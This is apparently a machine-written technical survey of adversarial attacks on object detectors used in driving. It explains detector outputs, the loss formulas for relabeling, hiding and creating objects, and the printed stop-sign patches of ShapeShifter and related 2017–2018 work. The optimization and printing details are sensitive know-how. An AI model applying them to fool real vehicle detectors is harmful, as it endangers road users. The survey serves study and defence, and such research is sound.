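# Attacks that change the label or move the box of a real object seen by an object detector

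## What a detector reports and the ways it can be wrong

An object detector is a model that takes an image and returns a list of the things in it. Each entry has a class (such as "car" or "stop sign"), a bounding box (a rectangle marking where the object is), and a confidence score (a number from 0 to 1 used to rank detections by strength). Self-driving cars use detectors to find signs and other road users, and traffic cameras use them to count and sort vehicles.

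An adversarial attack on a detector is a deliberate change to the image, or to the scene in front of the camera, that makes this list wrong. Many attacks try to remove an object from the list. Others keep the object in the list but falsify its entry, so that the detector reports a stop sign as a person or places a car that is straight ahead off to one side. Work on this second kind began with digital images in 2017 and had reached tests with vehicles by 2025 and 2026. Part of the interest in it comes from the claim that a confident false entry misleads a vehicle more than a missing one does. How an attacker falsifies an entry depends on how the detector builds the list.

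### From pixels to a list of boxes

*Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives a description that fits the common detectors. The model first produces far more candidates than there are objects. Each candidate has four numbers for its box (the centre's two coordinates, the width and the height), an objectness score that estimates the probability that the box contains any object, and a class score for each class the model can assign. A confidence threshold then removes low-scoring candidates, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes those that overlap a higher-scoring one, which leaves the final list.

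YOLO is the best-known one-stage detector, in which a single network produces boxes and classes together. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) divides the image into a grid and assigns each object to the cell that contains its centre. The original version has a 7 by 7 grid and two boxes per cell, so 98 boxes per image, with one set of class scores for each cell. Each box also has a confidence score, trained to equal the probability of an object multiplied by the overlap between the predicted box and the true one. At test time, the detector multiplies this confidence by the class score and ranks detections by the product. Later versions give every box its own class scores. *YOLOv3* (2018) predicts three boxes per cell at each of three scales, and each box has 85 numbers: four for the box, one for objectness and 80 for the classes of COCO, a standard set of labeled everyday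 photographs.

*YOLOv3* also changed how the class scores relate to each other, which matters for attacks. Many classifiers end in a softmax, a function that forces the scores to add up to 1, so one class can rise only if others fall. *YOLOv3* replaces it with an independent yes-or-no classifier for each class, because some datasets have overlapping labels such as "woman" and "person". One box can therefore score high as both a car and a bus.

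*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), the standard two-stage detector, first finds regions likely to contain objects and then classifies them. The first stage slides a small network over the image's feature map. At every position, the network considers nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. For each anchor, it estimates whether an object of any class is there and adjusts the edges to fit. An image of 1000 by 600 pixels has roughly 20,000 anchors. A first round of NMS reduces the proposals to about 2,000, and the detector can work from the best 300. The second stage comes from an earlier model, *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015). It computes a softmax over all the classes plus a "background" class for each proposal, and a separate refined box for each class. A change of class in Faster R-CNN can therefore move the box a little by itself, since the bus box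 and the car box for one region come from different outputs.

Both designs produce many overlapping candidates for one object, which makes the object harder to attack. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, note that several proposals of different sizes and shapes can cover one stop sign, and that an attack has to change the classification in all of them.

### Overlap, suppression and a worked example

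The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU). For two boxes A and B,

IoU(A, B) = area of A ∩ B / area of A ∪ B,

which is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. Its scale is less intuitive than it looks. If a box keeps its size and slides sideways by a fraction s of its width, the IoU with the original is (1 − s)/(1 + s). A slide of one fifth already brings it down to 0.67, and a slide of one third brings it to 0.5.

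NMS takes the candidate with the highest score, deletes every other candidate whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats with those that remain. The usual version compares only candidates of the same class. Girshick runs it independently for each class, as do the YOLO models attacked in *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* (Shapira, Bitton and colleagues, 2022). The paper uses a confidence threshold of 0.25 and an IoU limit of 0.45, which it describes as the common defaults.

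Suppose a YOLO-type detector has a candidate box around a car, with objectness 0.9, a car score of 0.8 and a bus score of 0.05. Multiplying the objectness by each class score gives 0.72 for car and 0.045 for bus. Only the car product passes the threshold of 0.25, so the detector reports a car with confidence 0.72. An attack then changes the class scores to 0.1 for car and 0.7 for bus without changing the objectness. The products become 0.09 and 0.63, so the detector reports a bus in the same place with confidence 0.63, nearly as high as before.

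A weaker attack might raise the bus score to 0.7 but lower the car score only to 0.4. These add up to more than 1, which independent classifiers allow but a softmax would not. The products are now 0.36 and 0.63, and both pass the threshold. NMS that runs separately for each class never compares them, so the list contains a car and a bus in the same spot. Shapira and colleagues call this a double detection. They attribute it to a patch changing the class of some overlapping candidates but not others. If the software keeps only the top class of each candidate, this is the only way a double detection can occur.

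Hiding the car would be simpler. If an attacker lowered objectness to 0.2, the car's product would fall to 0.16, and the candidate would be below the threshold whatever its class scores were. Relabeling has to keep the candidate above the threshold while changing its class. Shapira and colleagues found in training that candidates could disappear if the car score fell too fast before the bus score rose, so they gave more weight to raising the bus score. *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (Li and Shafto, 2024) likewise targets YOLOv3's objectness to make an object vanish and its class scores to mislabel it. The distinction is less clear in models whose classifier has a background class, because an attacker can hide an object by having the model classify it as background.

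### Four errors

Ordinary error analysis, which doesn't involve attacks, already has names for these failures. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) sorts every mistake a detector makes by whether the label matches and by the box's IoU with the true box. It usually counts a box as correctly placed if the IoU is above 0.5 and as on background if the IoU is below 0.1. Four of the resulting categories correspond to things an attacker might want.

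| Error | Label | IoU with the true box | Category in Bolya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | none | no box for the object | missed object |
| Creation | any | 0.1 or less with every real object | background error |
| Relabeling | wrong | 0.5 or more | classification error |
| Box shifting | right | between 0.1 and 0.5 | localization error |

They keep a fifth category for boxes with a wrong label and an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5, because an older scheme counted these as classification errors and so confused wrong labels with poorly placed boxes. Their sixth category, the duplicate, is a second box of the right class on an object that already has one. In their terms, a double detection is one correct detection plus one classification error, not a duplicate.

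*Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026) still uses this scheme, with the same six types and two cut-offs. So does *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026), which estimates the probability that each predicted box is wrong. The second paper has to leave missed objects out of that estimate because a missed object has no predicted box, and therefore no internal representation belonging to one. Similarly, a monitoring system can examine the detector's entry for a relabeled car, but it has no entry to examine for a hidden one.

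The cut-offs are rather coarse for measuring box shifting. By the formula above, a box can slide by almost a third of its width and still count as correct. For a car 1.8 metres wide, seen from behind, that is 0.6 metres, enough to matter in a lane. A box that slides by more than about four fifths of its width falls below 0.1 and is counted as a missed object and a background error, the same result as hiding plus creation, although the attacker only moved a box. Li and Shafto accept an IoU of 0.3 as a match, so even a slide of half the width passes. That does little harm in their study of vanishing and mislabeling, but a study of shifted boxes needs the displacement itself, in pixels or metres. Bolya and colleagues make a related point about ordinary errors, noting that a loose box is tolerable in tumour detection, where a person may correct the location by hand, but not for a robot gripper.

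### Strict relabeling and substitution

The table describes the final list, where two different events can produce the same entry, such as "person" where "stop sign" should be. In strict relabeling, the candidate that used to yield "stop sign" keeps its box and objectness, and only its class changes. In substitution, the attack suppresses the true detection and creates a separate false one on or beside the object.

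Digital attacks often aim at the strict kind. *TOG* (2020) starts from the output the attacker wants. For a vanishing attack, that is an empty list, and for a mislabeling attack, it is the detector's own correct output with a wrong label on each object. Chow and colleagues, who present the same family of attacks, define mislabeling as changing the class while keeping the same set of correct boxes. Li and Shafto do this for a single chosen object. The optimization may miss its target, so the result still needs checking.

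The simplest check is to compare the false box with the box from the clean image. If the false box covers only a corner of the object, substitution is the likely explanation. For example, Chen and colleagues computed a pattern meant to make a detector label a stop sign as a "sports ball". The pattern looks as if someone had painted a baseball or tennis ball on the sign's upper right, and the detector found a sports ball in that part of the sign. Arguably, it correctly detected a picture of a ball and missed the stop sign. This explanation does not extend to their "person" pattern, which has no recognizable human features. An early attack by Lu and colleagues in 2017 looks closer to strict relabeling. In *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023) report that the detector located the stop sign correctly but classified it as something else, such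 as a vase.

A created box could happen to fit the whole object, so even a matching box does not prove relabeling. The candidates before NMS give better evidence. If the candidate that produced the clean detection keeps its objectness while its class scores switch, the attack is strict relabeling. If its objectness collapses and a different candidate produces the detection instead, the attack is substitution. Shapira and colleagues already match clean detections to pre-NMS candidates by IoU to train their patch, so at least some experiments have the data for this check. Someone without access to the model could photograph the pattern on a blank wall. If the detector reports a "person" there, the pattern works without a stop sign, which suggests creation.

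### What the attacker knows and controls

An untargeted attack succeeds if the output is wrong in any way, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong output. Against a detector, an untargeted attack may make objects vanish, mislabel them or invent new ones. Chow and colleagues count any of these as success, so an untargeted success rate does not measure how often the attack changes a label.

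Attackers with white-box access have the model's architecture and weights, and can compute how each pixel affects the output. A typical attack, in the form Li and Shafto use, repeats the step

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) − α · sign(∇L(x(t), y′)) ].

Here x(t) is the image after t steps, y′ is the output the attacker wants, L is the loss (the mismatch between the detector's output and y′), α is the step size, and Π clips the image back into the permitted range. The loss has the same objectness, box and class terms as in training. The untargeted version replaces y′ with the correct output and the minus sign with a plus, to increase the loss. Black-box attackers don't have the model's weights. They can search for an attack by querying the model, train a substitute model on its outputs, or compute the attack on a different model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

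In a digital test, the researcher edits the pixels that enter the model. A real attacker can seldom do this, as Chen and colleagues stress, and must change something in front of the camera. Attackers usually use an adversarial patch, a visible pattern confined to one region, which they print and put on the object or display nearby. At least in digital tests, the patch does not always have to touch its target. Li and Shafto altered the pixels of a sink and made one detector report a separate oven as a microwave with confidence 0.96. Physical tests tend to follow two steps that Pavlitska and colleagues trace to early work on sign classifiers, first taking photographs in a stationary setting and then recording video from a car driving past.

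A pattern tuned to one exact image tends to fail when the camera moves. Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with this by optimizing over many simulated views at once. In the form Chen and colleagues give for a classifier, and then extend to all of Faster R-CNN's proposals, the attacker looks for the pattern p that minimizes

E[ L(F(M_t(x, p)), y′) ] + c · ‖p − p₀‖².

M_t takes the pattern, rotates, scales and moves it by a random transformation t, and pastes it onto a background photograph x. F is the model, and E is the average over random backgrounds and transformations. The last term keeps the pattern close to the original sign p₀. Lowering c allows a more conspicuous pattern that survives real viewing conditions better. EOT makes the pattern robust only to the variation that the attacker simulates. Chen and colleagues did not simulate steep viewing angles, which they think is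 why their signs worked poorly at 60 degrees. Eykholt and colleagues, whose work Pavlitska and colleagues survey, thought synthetic transformations were too narrow in general, so they added real photographs taken at different distances and angles and in different lighting.

Printing brings its own losses. Optimization left to itself tends to produce fine-grained noise, which a printer smears and a distant camera cannot resolve. Total variation loss penalizes it. For a patch with pixel values p(i,k), Shapira and colleagues add the term

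TV = Σ √( (p(i,k) − p(i+1,k))² + (p(i,k) − p(i,k+1))² ),

which is small when neighbouring pixels are alike, so the result has smooth patches of colour. Some attacks also include a non-printability score, a penalty on colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

### From one frame to a drive

In a driving system, a tracker links the detector's boxes from successive frames into one record per object, with a position and an estimated velocity. It usually waits for several frames before it starts or drops a record. A prediction module extrapolates where each tracked object will go, and a planner then chooses a path and a speed based on what the objects are and where they are. Because the tracker waits, it may filter out an error in a single frame, but a smaller error that persists may affect braking or steering.

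Success rates from different papers are hard to compare, mainly because the papers count different things. Chen and colleagues count views. Their printed "person" sign succeeded in 87% of 15 indoor photographs, while in a drive-by video of the same design, the detector reported a person in 190 of 405 frames, or 47%. Both figures are correct, but the first comes from photographs taken at chosen distances and the second from consecutive frames filmed from a moving car. Shapira and colleagues count car objects and have 1,084 in 500 test frames from one traffic camera. A car that crosses the view is counted again in each frame where it appears, so their "per object" rate is closer to a rate per car per frame.

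Papers also differ in what they count as a successful attack. Chen and colleagues require the target class to have the highest confidence of all the classes detected. In Shapira and colleagues' main digital test, the patch switched 94.6% of the cars to "bus", with 12.2% double detections. Those figures add up to more than 100%, so some of the cars counted as switched were also still detected as cars. Mean average precision, the standard summary of a detector's accuracy over a whole dataset, is of little use here. Li and Shafto don't use it because they want to know whether the attack changed one particular object.

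No formula converts an attack's success rate per frame into a success rate per drive, because the outcome depends on which frames are wrong. Take a ten-second approach to a sign at 24 frames per second, with half of the 240 frames wrong. If the wrong frames alternate with correct ones, a tracker may smooth them away, but if they fill the last five seconds, the vehicle has no correct detection as it reaches the sign. If frames were independent, a 90% success rate per frame would give a 35% chance that ten given frames in a row are all wrong, but they are not independent, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same view. A rate per drive has to be measured by driving, with a criterion such as "the car failed to stop", and it depends on the tracker, the planner and the speed as well as the patch.

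## Digital relabeling succeeds and printed stop signs fail, 2017

By 2017, researchers had spent several years fooling image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) extended this to detectors with an attack that tries to put a wrong label on every object in an image. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* (Wei, Liang and colleagues, 2018) calls it the first attack on object detection. The attack treats a detector as a classifier that runs many times on one image, once for each region that might contain an object. An attacker who can change one classification can try to change all of them together.

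### The dense attack

The attack, called Dense Adversary Generation, targets Faster R-CNN. It runs the detector's first stage on the clean image and keeps each proposed region that has an IoU above 0.1 with a real object and a score above 0.1 for that object's class. It then randomly reassigns the classes for the image, mapping each class to a different one. If "dog" maps to "train", the attack tries to make the detector label every kept region on every dog as "train".

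For an image X with kept regions t₁ to t_N, where region n has the true class l_n and the assigned wrong class l′_n, the loss is

L = Σ [ f(X, t_n, l_n) − f(X, t_n, l′_n) ].

Here f is the score of a class for a region, before the softmax. Minimizing L lowers the score of the true class and raises the score of the wrong class across all the regions. Each step adds up the gradients from the regions that the model still classifies correctly, scales the result so that no pixel value changes by more than 0.5 out of 255, and applies it to the image. The loop ends when the model no longer classifies any region correctly, or after 150 steps. The loop took 40 to 50 steps on average, and the attack failed to converge on fewer than 1% of images.

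Choosing which regions to attack is difficult because changing the image also changes which regions the first stage proposes, and the detector may classify the new ones correctly. Xie and colleagues dealt with this by raising the IoU limit of the first stage's NMS from 0.70 to 0.90 while they computed the attack, which left about 3,000 proposals per image instead of 300. Two equal-sized boxes 100 pixels wide have an IoU of 0.70 if one is shifted sideways by 18 pixels, and 0.90 if the shift is 5 pixels. With proposals this dense, a new one will probably fall within a few pixels of one the detector already misclassifies, and the wrong classification tends to carry over. In their tests, a higher limit made the attack stronger but slower to compute.

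They tested the attack on 4,952 images from Pascal VOC, a standard dataset with 20 object classes. The detectors were versions of Faster R-CNN built on two image networks, ZFNet and the deeper VGG-16, and trained on Pascal VOC images from 2007 alone or from both 2007 and 2012. They also tested the altered images on R-FCN, another two-stage detector, which they had not used to compute any attack. The table gives mean average precision in percent.

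| Attack computed on | ZFNet, 2007 | ZFNet, 2007 and 2012 | VGG-16, 2007 | VGG-16, 2007 and 2012 | R-FCN, 101 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 58.7 | 61.1 | 69.1 | 72.1 | 78.1 |
| ZFNet, 2007 and 2012 | 13.1 | 2.0 | 64.6 | 68.2 | 74.7 |
| VGG-16, 2007 and 2012 | 56.1 | 58.6 | 31.8 | 3.4 | 72.8 |
| Sum of both | 13.2 | 2.1 | 28.9 | 4.3 | 67.3 |

The attack removed nearly all the accuracy of the model it was computed on, with changes that averaged less than one brightness level out of 255. The same changes barely reduced accuracy when their rows and columns were shuffled, so the damage came from their exact arrangement, not the amount of noise.

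These figures do not show how often an object received its assigned label, because a missed object lowers mean average precision too. The algorithm doesn't guarantee that label either, because it drops a region from the calculation as soon as any wrong class scores higher than the true one. The definition also counts "background" as a class, so the reassignment would map an object's class to background about one time in twenty, which amounts to hiding the object. Chow and colleagues accordingly class the attack as untargeted. It is better evidence that an attacker can make the labels wrong across a whole image than that an attacker can choose the new labels.

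The attack transferred well between detectors built on the same network and poorly otherwise. When computed on VGG-16, it lowered the accuracy of the ZFNet detectors by less than three points. Adding the two sets of changes together worked better and lowered R-FCN's accuracy by almost 11 points. Wei and colleagues later found that the attack reduced the accuracy of Faster R-CNN from 0.70 to 0.05, but that of SSD, a one-stage detector, only from 0.68 to 0.64. The attack took 9.3 seconds per image and had to be computed separately for each one. To fool a passing car, an attacker needs one pattern that works on a physical object in all the images the car takes.

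### Printed signs in front of a detector

Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois doubted that such a pattern existed. For *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017), they photographed stop signs from a car, cropped 100 of the photographs to the sign and altered the crops with three standard methods to attack YOLO. They printed the results on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres to imitate a full-size sign a few metres away.

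At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered prints but only 29% of those altered by the most effective method. At 1.5 metres, the figures were 28% and 27%. The group concluded that distance destroys the pattern. That may be right, but at 1.5 metres YOLO already missed almost three quarters of the unaltered prints, so the attack had few detections to prevent.

They also attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it while a windshield camera recorded two frames per second. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. It reported one as a sports ball in two frames, which they attributed to low resolution and ordinary detector error. In the laboratory, with the camera about 20 centimetres from a print, YOLO reported an altered sign as a toilet from one angle but always recognized the clean sign beside it. They concluded that a car could take a rolling majority vote over its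 frames and ignore such errors.

The attack was weak. Lu and colleagues pushed YOLO's entire output, including the box coordinates, towards zero, which is a way to hide an object rather than relabel it. They acknowledged that much of the effort went into changing irrelevant numbers. They also computed each pattern for a single photograph, without simulating changes in distance or angle. Ian Goodfellow, a Google researcher who had done much of the early work on adversarial examples, read the results differently. In Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*, he said that the examples "do clearly interfere" with the detector, and the figures at 0.5 metres support this.

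OpenAI replied within days with *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017), which confirmed that ordinary adversarial images are fragile. Enlarging an altered picture of a cat by a factor of 1.002 restored the correct label. Athalye then optimized the picture over random sizes and rotations, as EOT does, and it still fooled the classifier when resized and rotated. This answered the objection about distance and angle, but only for a classifier.

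The group's second paper tested signs made by other researchers. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) had put black and white stickers on a stop sign, which caused a road-sign classifier to label it as a 45 mph speed limit. This worked in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the frames from a moving car. In October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that they had run the same pictures and videos through YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Both detectors found every altered sign in the published pictures. In the videos, they detected the altered signs about as well as the real ones. The paper gives no detection rates and describes the effect as too strong to need significance tests.

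### Crops, boxes and viewing angles

Lu and colleagues attributed the difference to how each kind of model receives the sign. Eykholt and colleagues cropped each image to the sign, resized the crop to 32 by 32 pixels and passed it to the classifier. Lu and colleagues argued that this removed most of the effect of distance and viewing angle. The resized image also has only 1,024 pixels, nearly all of them on the sign, so an attacker has fewer to change. A detector has to find the sign in the full image. Each cell of the original YOLO covers 64 by 64 pixels, and the network also uses pixels outside the box. The July results suggest that the surroundings matter, since cropping the unaltered photographs had reduced YOLO's detection rate from 30% to 11%.

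The detector's boxes are also inexact, and its measured accuracy falls quickly when the IoU threshold rises above the usual 0.5. So as the camera moves, the sign's position within the box changes slightly from frame to frame, and a pattern that depends on its position in the box may fail.

Finally, the pattern has to work at every distance, at every angle and in all lighting during the approach. Lu and colleagues thought this unlikely, arguing that adversarial images must be rare because models would otherwise do badly on ordinary test images. A sign that fools a model from all directions needs a connected family of such images, varying in two angles and one scale. They saw no reason for a network's errors to form such a family, and thought it simpler to suppose that the close cropping had removed the problem. They claimed only that nobody had shown a physical pattern that fooled a detector,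 not that detectors were immune.

### Which difficulties were real

The shifting boxes were an obstacle. Xie and colleagues had met the same problem in digital images, where the detector could recover by proposing new regions, and they overcame it by using ten times as many proposals. A detector's search for its own box means an attack needs more computation, but it did not protect Faster R-CNN from an attacker who had planned for it. Lu and colleagues wrote in October that they knew only of attacks on classifiers, although the dense attack had been public since March.

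Distance and angle are equally real obstacles, but they are not specific to detectors. Athalye had already shown with an image of a cat that an optimizer can find a pattern that stays adversarial over a range of views. The network's errors don't have to be consistent across views in general, because the attacker searches for a pattern on which they are. This robustness makes the pattern more visible, and Lu and colleagues pointed out that the version of the cat robust to rotation had obvious artifacts.

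The October experiment is weaker evidence about detectors than its title suggests. Eykholt and colleagues had computed their stickers against a small classifier of road signs, and they described detectors as outside the scope of their paper. The YOLO and Faster R-CNN models were trained on COCO, which, as Pavlitska and colleagues note, includes stop signs but no other traffic signs, so they could not have output "speed limit 45" whatever the stickers looked like. The experiment changed the model, its training data and its list of classes as well as the cropping, so the stickers may have failed simply because they transferred poorly to the new models. This is plausible because Xie and colleagues' attacks often lost most of their effect between two versions of Faster R-CNN, although the comparison is loose, since their changes were far fainter than stickers. Lu and colleagues could have isolated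 the effect of the crop by running the original classifier on boxes drawn by a detector, but they did not.

Their July data contain a small counterexample. They had also altered 30 signs to fool a sign classifier and shown the prints to YOLO. At 1.5 metres, one method reduced detection from 30% to 7%, or from about nine signs to two. These patterns were coarser than the ones computed against YOLO, so they were better preserved at that distance. With so few signs and no comparison with random noise of the same strength, the drop could mean only that heavy blotches make a sign harder to detect.

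The attack that Chow and colleagues later developed for detectors takes the same kind of signed gradient steps as attacks on classifiers, with a different loss. Their claim that attack techniques for classifiers "are not applicable" to detectors, because a detector has to locate and classify many objects at once, is therefore too strong if it refers to the optimization. It is more plausible for finished patterns, since there is no reason to expect a pattern computed for a single fixed crop to work on thousands of overlapping candidates. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), the full paper that followed from the sticker work, also found the classifier stickers insufficient for detectors.

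### The reversal in December

The first people to overturn the conclusion were three of its authors. In early December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, computed one pattern over frames from 12 videos of a camera approaching stop signs. They minimized

Φ(T) = (1/N) Σ max φ(b),

where T is the pattern, the sum runs over N frames with T pasted onto the sign, and the maximum is the highest stop-sign score φ of any box b in that frame. Averaging over frames deals with the changing view, and taking the maximum over boxes deals with the detector's own search. The loss names no replacement class, so any relabeling is a by-product.

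In digital tests, Faster R-CNN detected the three adversarial stop signs in 1 of 110, 10 of 110 and 1 of 40 frames. Most of this effect disappeared when the signs were printed. The detector found the first two printed signs in 65% and 43% of frames, close to its 58% and 48% for a real sign nearby. Only the third, which had by far the most extreme pattern, clearly reduced detection, to 37% against 74% for the real sign. It worked mainly at far and medium range, where Faster R-CNN found it in 22 of 140 frames, compared with 56 of 69 at near range.

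Most of this evidence shows the detector missing the sign rather than relabeling it. Pavlitska and colleagues cite a stop sign relabeled as a vase, but this happened in a single edited photograph, after small changes confined to the sign. When the changes covered the whole photograph, the detector missed the sign instead. In the edited videos, the detector either missed the sign or called it a kite, and the published counts do not separate the two. Lu and colleagues still saw box prediction as "a form of natural defense", because every pattern that worked across views needed large changes. They also reported that patterns confined to a small part of the sign failed in all but a few cases.

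Later that month, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) reported in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* that such partial patterns had worked. They put two coloured rectangles on a real stop sign, one above the word and one below, and YOLOv2 either mislabeled the sign or missed it. The stickers also fooled Faster R-CNN in many video frames, although the group had computed them only for YOLO. Their method had to simulate more physical conditions than the classifier attack did, and the pattern had to work wherever the sign appeared in the image. Both requirements match difficulties that Lu and colleagues had described.

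The note is a few pages long and gives no success rates. Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) report in *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* that both detectors recognized the sign only from about 3 to 4 feet, roughly a metre. A majority vote over frames would not help a car in that case, because nearly all the frames before the last metre are wrong in the same way. However, the video mostly shows the detectors missing the stop sign rather than giving it a different label.

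## Stop signs read as persons and stickers read as stop signs, 2018 to 2019

By the end of 2017, researchers could print a pattern that made a detector miss a stop sign, but not one that made it report the sign as a class of their choice. Chen and colleagues managed the latter in April 2018 with an attack called ShapeShifter, which Pavlitska and colleagues list as the first targeted attack on stop signs in a general-purpose detector. That year, two other groups published attacks using stickers and posters that a detector reported as stop signs although no sign was there. All three groups also measured how often a detector stopped reporting a real or printed stop sign, so their results allow a rough comparison of relabeling, creating and hiding stop signs in physical tests.

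### A loss over every proposal

ShapeShifter attacks a publicly available copy of Faster R-CNN trained on COCO. Because any proposal that covers the sign can yield a correct detection, the attack averages its loss over all of them. In the notation of the EOT formula given earlier, the attacker looks for the sign design p that minimizes

E[ (1/m) Σ L(F_i(M_t(x, p)), y′) ] + c · ‖p − p₀‖².

Here m is the number of proposals, and F_i is the second stage's class output for proposal i. The rest is as before, including the last term, which keeps the design close to an ordinary stop sign.

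Improving the design requires a gradient, which measures how a small change in each pixel changes the loss. The pruning between the two stages has no useful gradient, because NMS either keeps a proposal or deletes it. At each step, Chen and colleagues therefore ran the first stage on the current design and treated the coordinates of the proposals that NMS kept as constants while they computed the gradient through the second stage. They then changed the design slightly and ran the first stage again. They don't prove that this shortcut works in general, but they found it good enough in practice.

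The last term of the formula was a poor measure of what people notice. When c was small enough for a robust pattern, the optimizer produced signs that were hard to recognize as stop signs. People notice colour changes more on light surfaces, so Chen and colleagues let the optimizer change only the red part of the sign, not the white lettering. Because the word "STOP" stayed legible, the optimizer could make much larger changes to the red.

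They made a strong and a faint version of each of three designs, one aimed at "person", one at "sports ball" and one at no particular class, and picked c by hand for each version. They chose the two targets because both are fairly similar to a stop sign in size and shape. In principle, the method works with any class. However, the detector easily found small kites but could not find trucks that were too small, so a distant stop sign would be hard to pass off as a truck.

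The formula counts "background" as being as wrong as "stop sign", so it favors relabeling the sign, not hiding it. But it has no term for the box, so the "person" box doesn't have to fit the sign, and a small proposal on one corner counts as much as one around the whole sign.

### Indoor photographs and drive-by videos

Chen and colleagues photographed each printed sign indoors from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They also drove towards the strong versions in a parking lot at 5 to 15 mph, starting about 200 feet (60 metres) away, with an ordinary stop sign beside the printed one. The table shows how many photographs or video frames gave each result for the strong versions. For the photographs, it counts only the highest-scoring label.

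| Design | Test | Target label | Another wrong label | Nothing | Stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 15 photographs | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Person | 405 frames | 190 | 0 | 214 | 1 |
| Sports ball | 15 photographs | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Sports ball | 445 frames | 161 | 0 | 284 | 0 |
| No target | 15 photographs | none set | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| No target | 367 frames | none set | 6 | 361 | 0 |

The paper's main figures come from the photographs, in which the strong "person" design succeeded 87% of the time and the strong "sports ball" design 40%. The faint versions succeeded 13% and 27% of the time, respectively. Some of that difference may come from the printing, because the group printed the strong and faint signs on different printers to save time.

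The 87% success rate also depends on the confidence threshold. Chen and colleagues lowered it from the default of 50% to 30% and described this as a stricter test of their attack. The lower threshold does make hiding the sign harder, because the true label has to score below 30%, but it makes relabeling easier, because weaker "person" detections count. Four of the 13 "person" detections scored between 41% and 49%, so the default threshold would give 9 successes in 15, or 60%. Of the five photographs taken from 20 feet or more, only one would still count as a success.

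A photograph could also count as a success if the detector reported both a person and a stop sign but scored the person higher. The stop sign had the top score in only one photograph of the "person" design, but another table in the paper shows that the same model detected a stop sign in three. The other two appear to be double detections. If those two are not counted as successes, the design succeeded in 11 of 15 photographs.

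The detector labeled the "sports ball" design a cake more often than a ball. It reported a cake in most photographs from 15 feet or less and a ball in all of those from 20 feet or more, usually with confidence above 90%. Judging by these photographs, a detector in a car approaching the sign would report a ball first and then a cake. Both labels are wrong, so both count toward the design's 93% untargeted success rate, but only the ball was the attacker's target.

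From the moving car, the detector missed the printed signs more often than it relabeled them. It reported nothing in 53% of the frames for the "person" design, 64% for the "sports ball" design and 98% for the design with no target. Results for this last design differed the most between the indoor and driving tests. Indoors, the detector labeled the sign a clock in nine photographs, seven times with 99% confidence. From the car, it never reported a clock, only a bird, in six frames.

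Distance and blur alone cannot explain the misses, because the detector found the ordinary sign beside the printed one in every frame. The patterns removed the label "stop sign" from all but one of the 1,217 frames, but the two targeted designs produced their chosen label in only 47% and 36%, even though the loss aimed at relabeling. One possible explanation is that the two effects need different amounts of visible detail. A large change to the red surface may be enough to hide the stop sign's identity from far away, whereas features that suggest a person or a ball may only be visible from closer. The "sports ball" detections did appear as the car got closer, which is consistent with this explanation, but Chen and colleagues did not test it.

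Even the 36% is probably substitution, since the detector found the ball in the part of the sign that looks like one. The loss allows this, because a small proposal there could be labeled "sports ball" while the proposals around the whole sign became background. The "person" design may work differently, but the paper does not report how well the "person" boxes fitted the sign. The group tried the pattern only on a stop sign, but suggested that an attacker could put similar patterns on a street light or a trash bin, which would be creation.

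### Other detectors and the authors' doubts

Chen and colleagues also ran the indoor photographs of the strong signs through other detectors trained on COCO and counted how often each still detected a stop sign. They describe these as eight other models, but one of the eight in their table is the model they attacked. The remaining seven still detected the stop sign in 60 of 105 cases for the "person" design, 75 for the "sports ball" design and 102 for the design with no target.

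These totals combine very different results. A version of Faster R-CNN built on the Inception-ResNet-v2 network detected the stop sign in one photograph of the "person" design and none of the "sports ball" design. Another version, built on ResNet-101, detected it in 15 photographs of the first design and 13 of the second. SSD with the small MobileNet-v2 network, a one-stage detector, missed the stop sign in 13 of 15 photographs of the "person" design, so the attack sometimes transferred to a quite different architecture and failed on a more similar one. These counts cover only the loss of the true label, and the paper does not report whether any of these models detected a person. It therefore gives some evidence that hiding transfers, but none that relabeling does.

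The authors thought that many real vehicle systems probably do not use an off-the-shelf detector, and that a safety-critical system has little reason to look for sports balls. They wrote that whether the attack would work on such a system "remains to be shown". They also expected people to notice the altered signs, but not to mistake them for something else. The pattern covers all the red on the sign, so an attacker would have to replace the sign or cover it with a full-size print rather than add a few stickers.

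### Stickers that a detector reports as stop signs

Relabeling can use a box that the real object already produces. In creation, the pattern has to produce the box as well as the class. Eykholt and colleagues described an attack of this kind on YOLOv2 in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. They placed the sticker at random positions in a scene and optimized it in two stages, first raising the objectness of a box until it passed 0.2 and then raising the probability of "stop sign" in that box. Their version of YOLOv2 kept any box for which the product of the two numbers was above 0.1, so a class probability just over 0.5 was enough. (The printed formula has the two stages the wrong way round, but the text and the thresholds make the order clear.)

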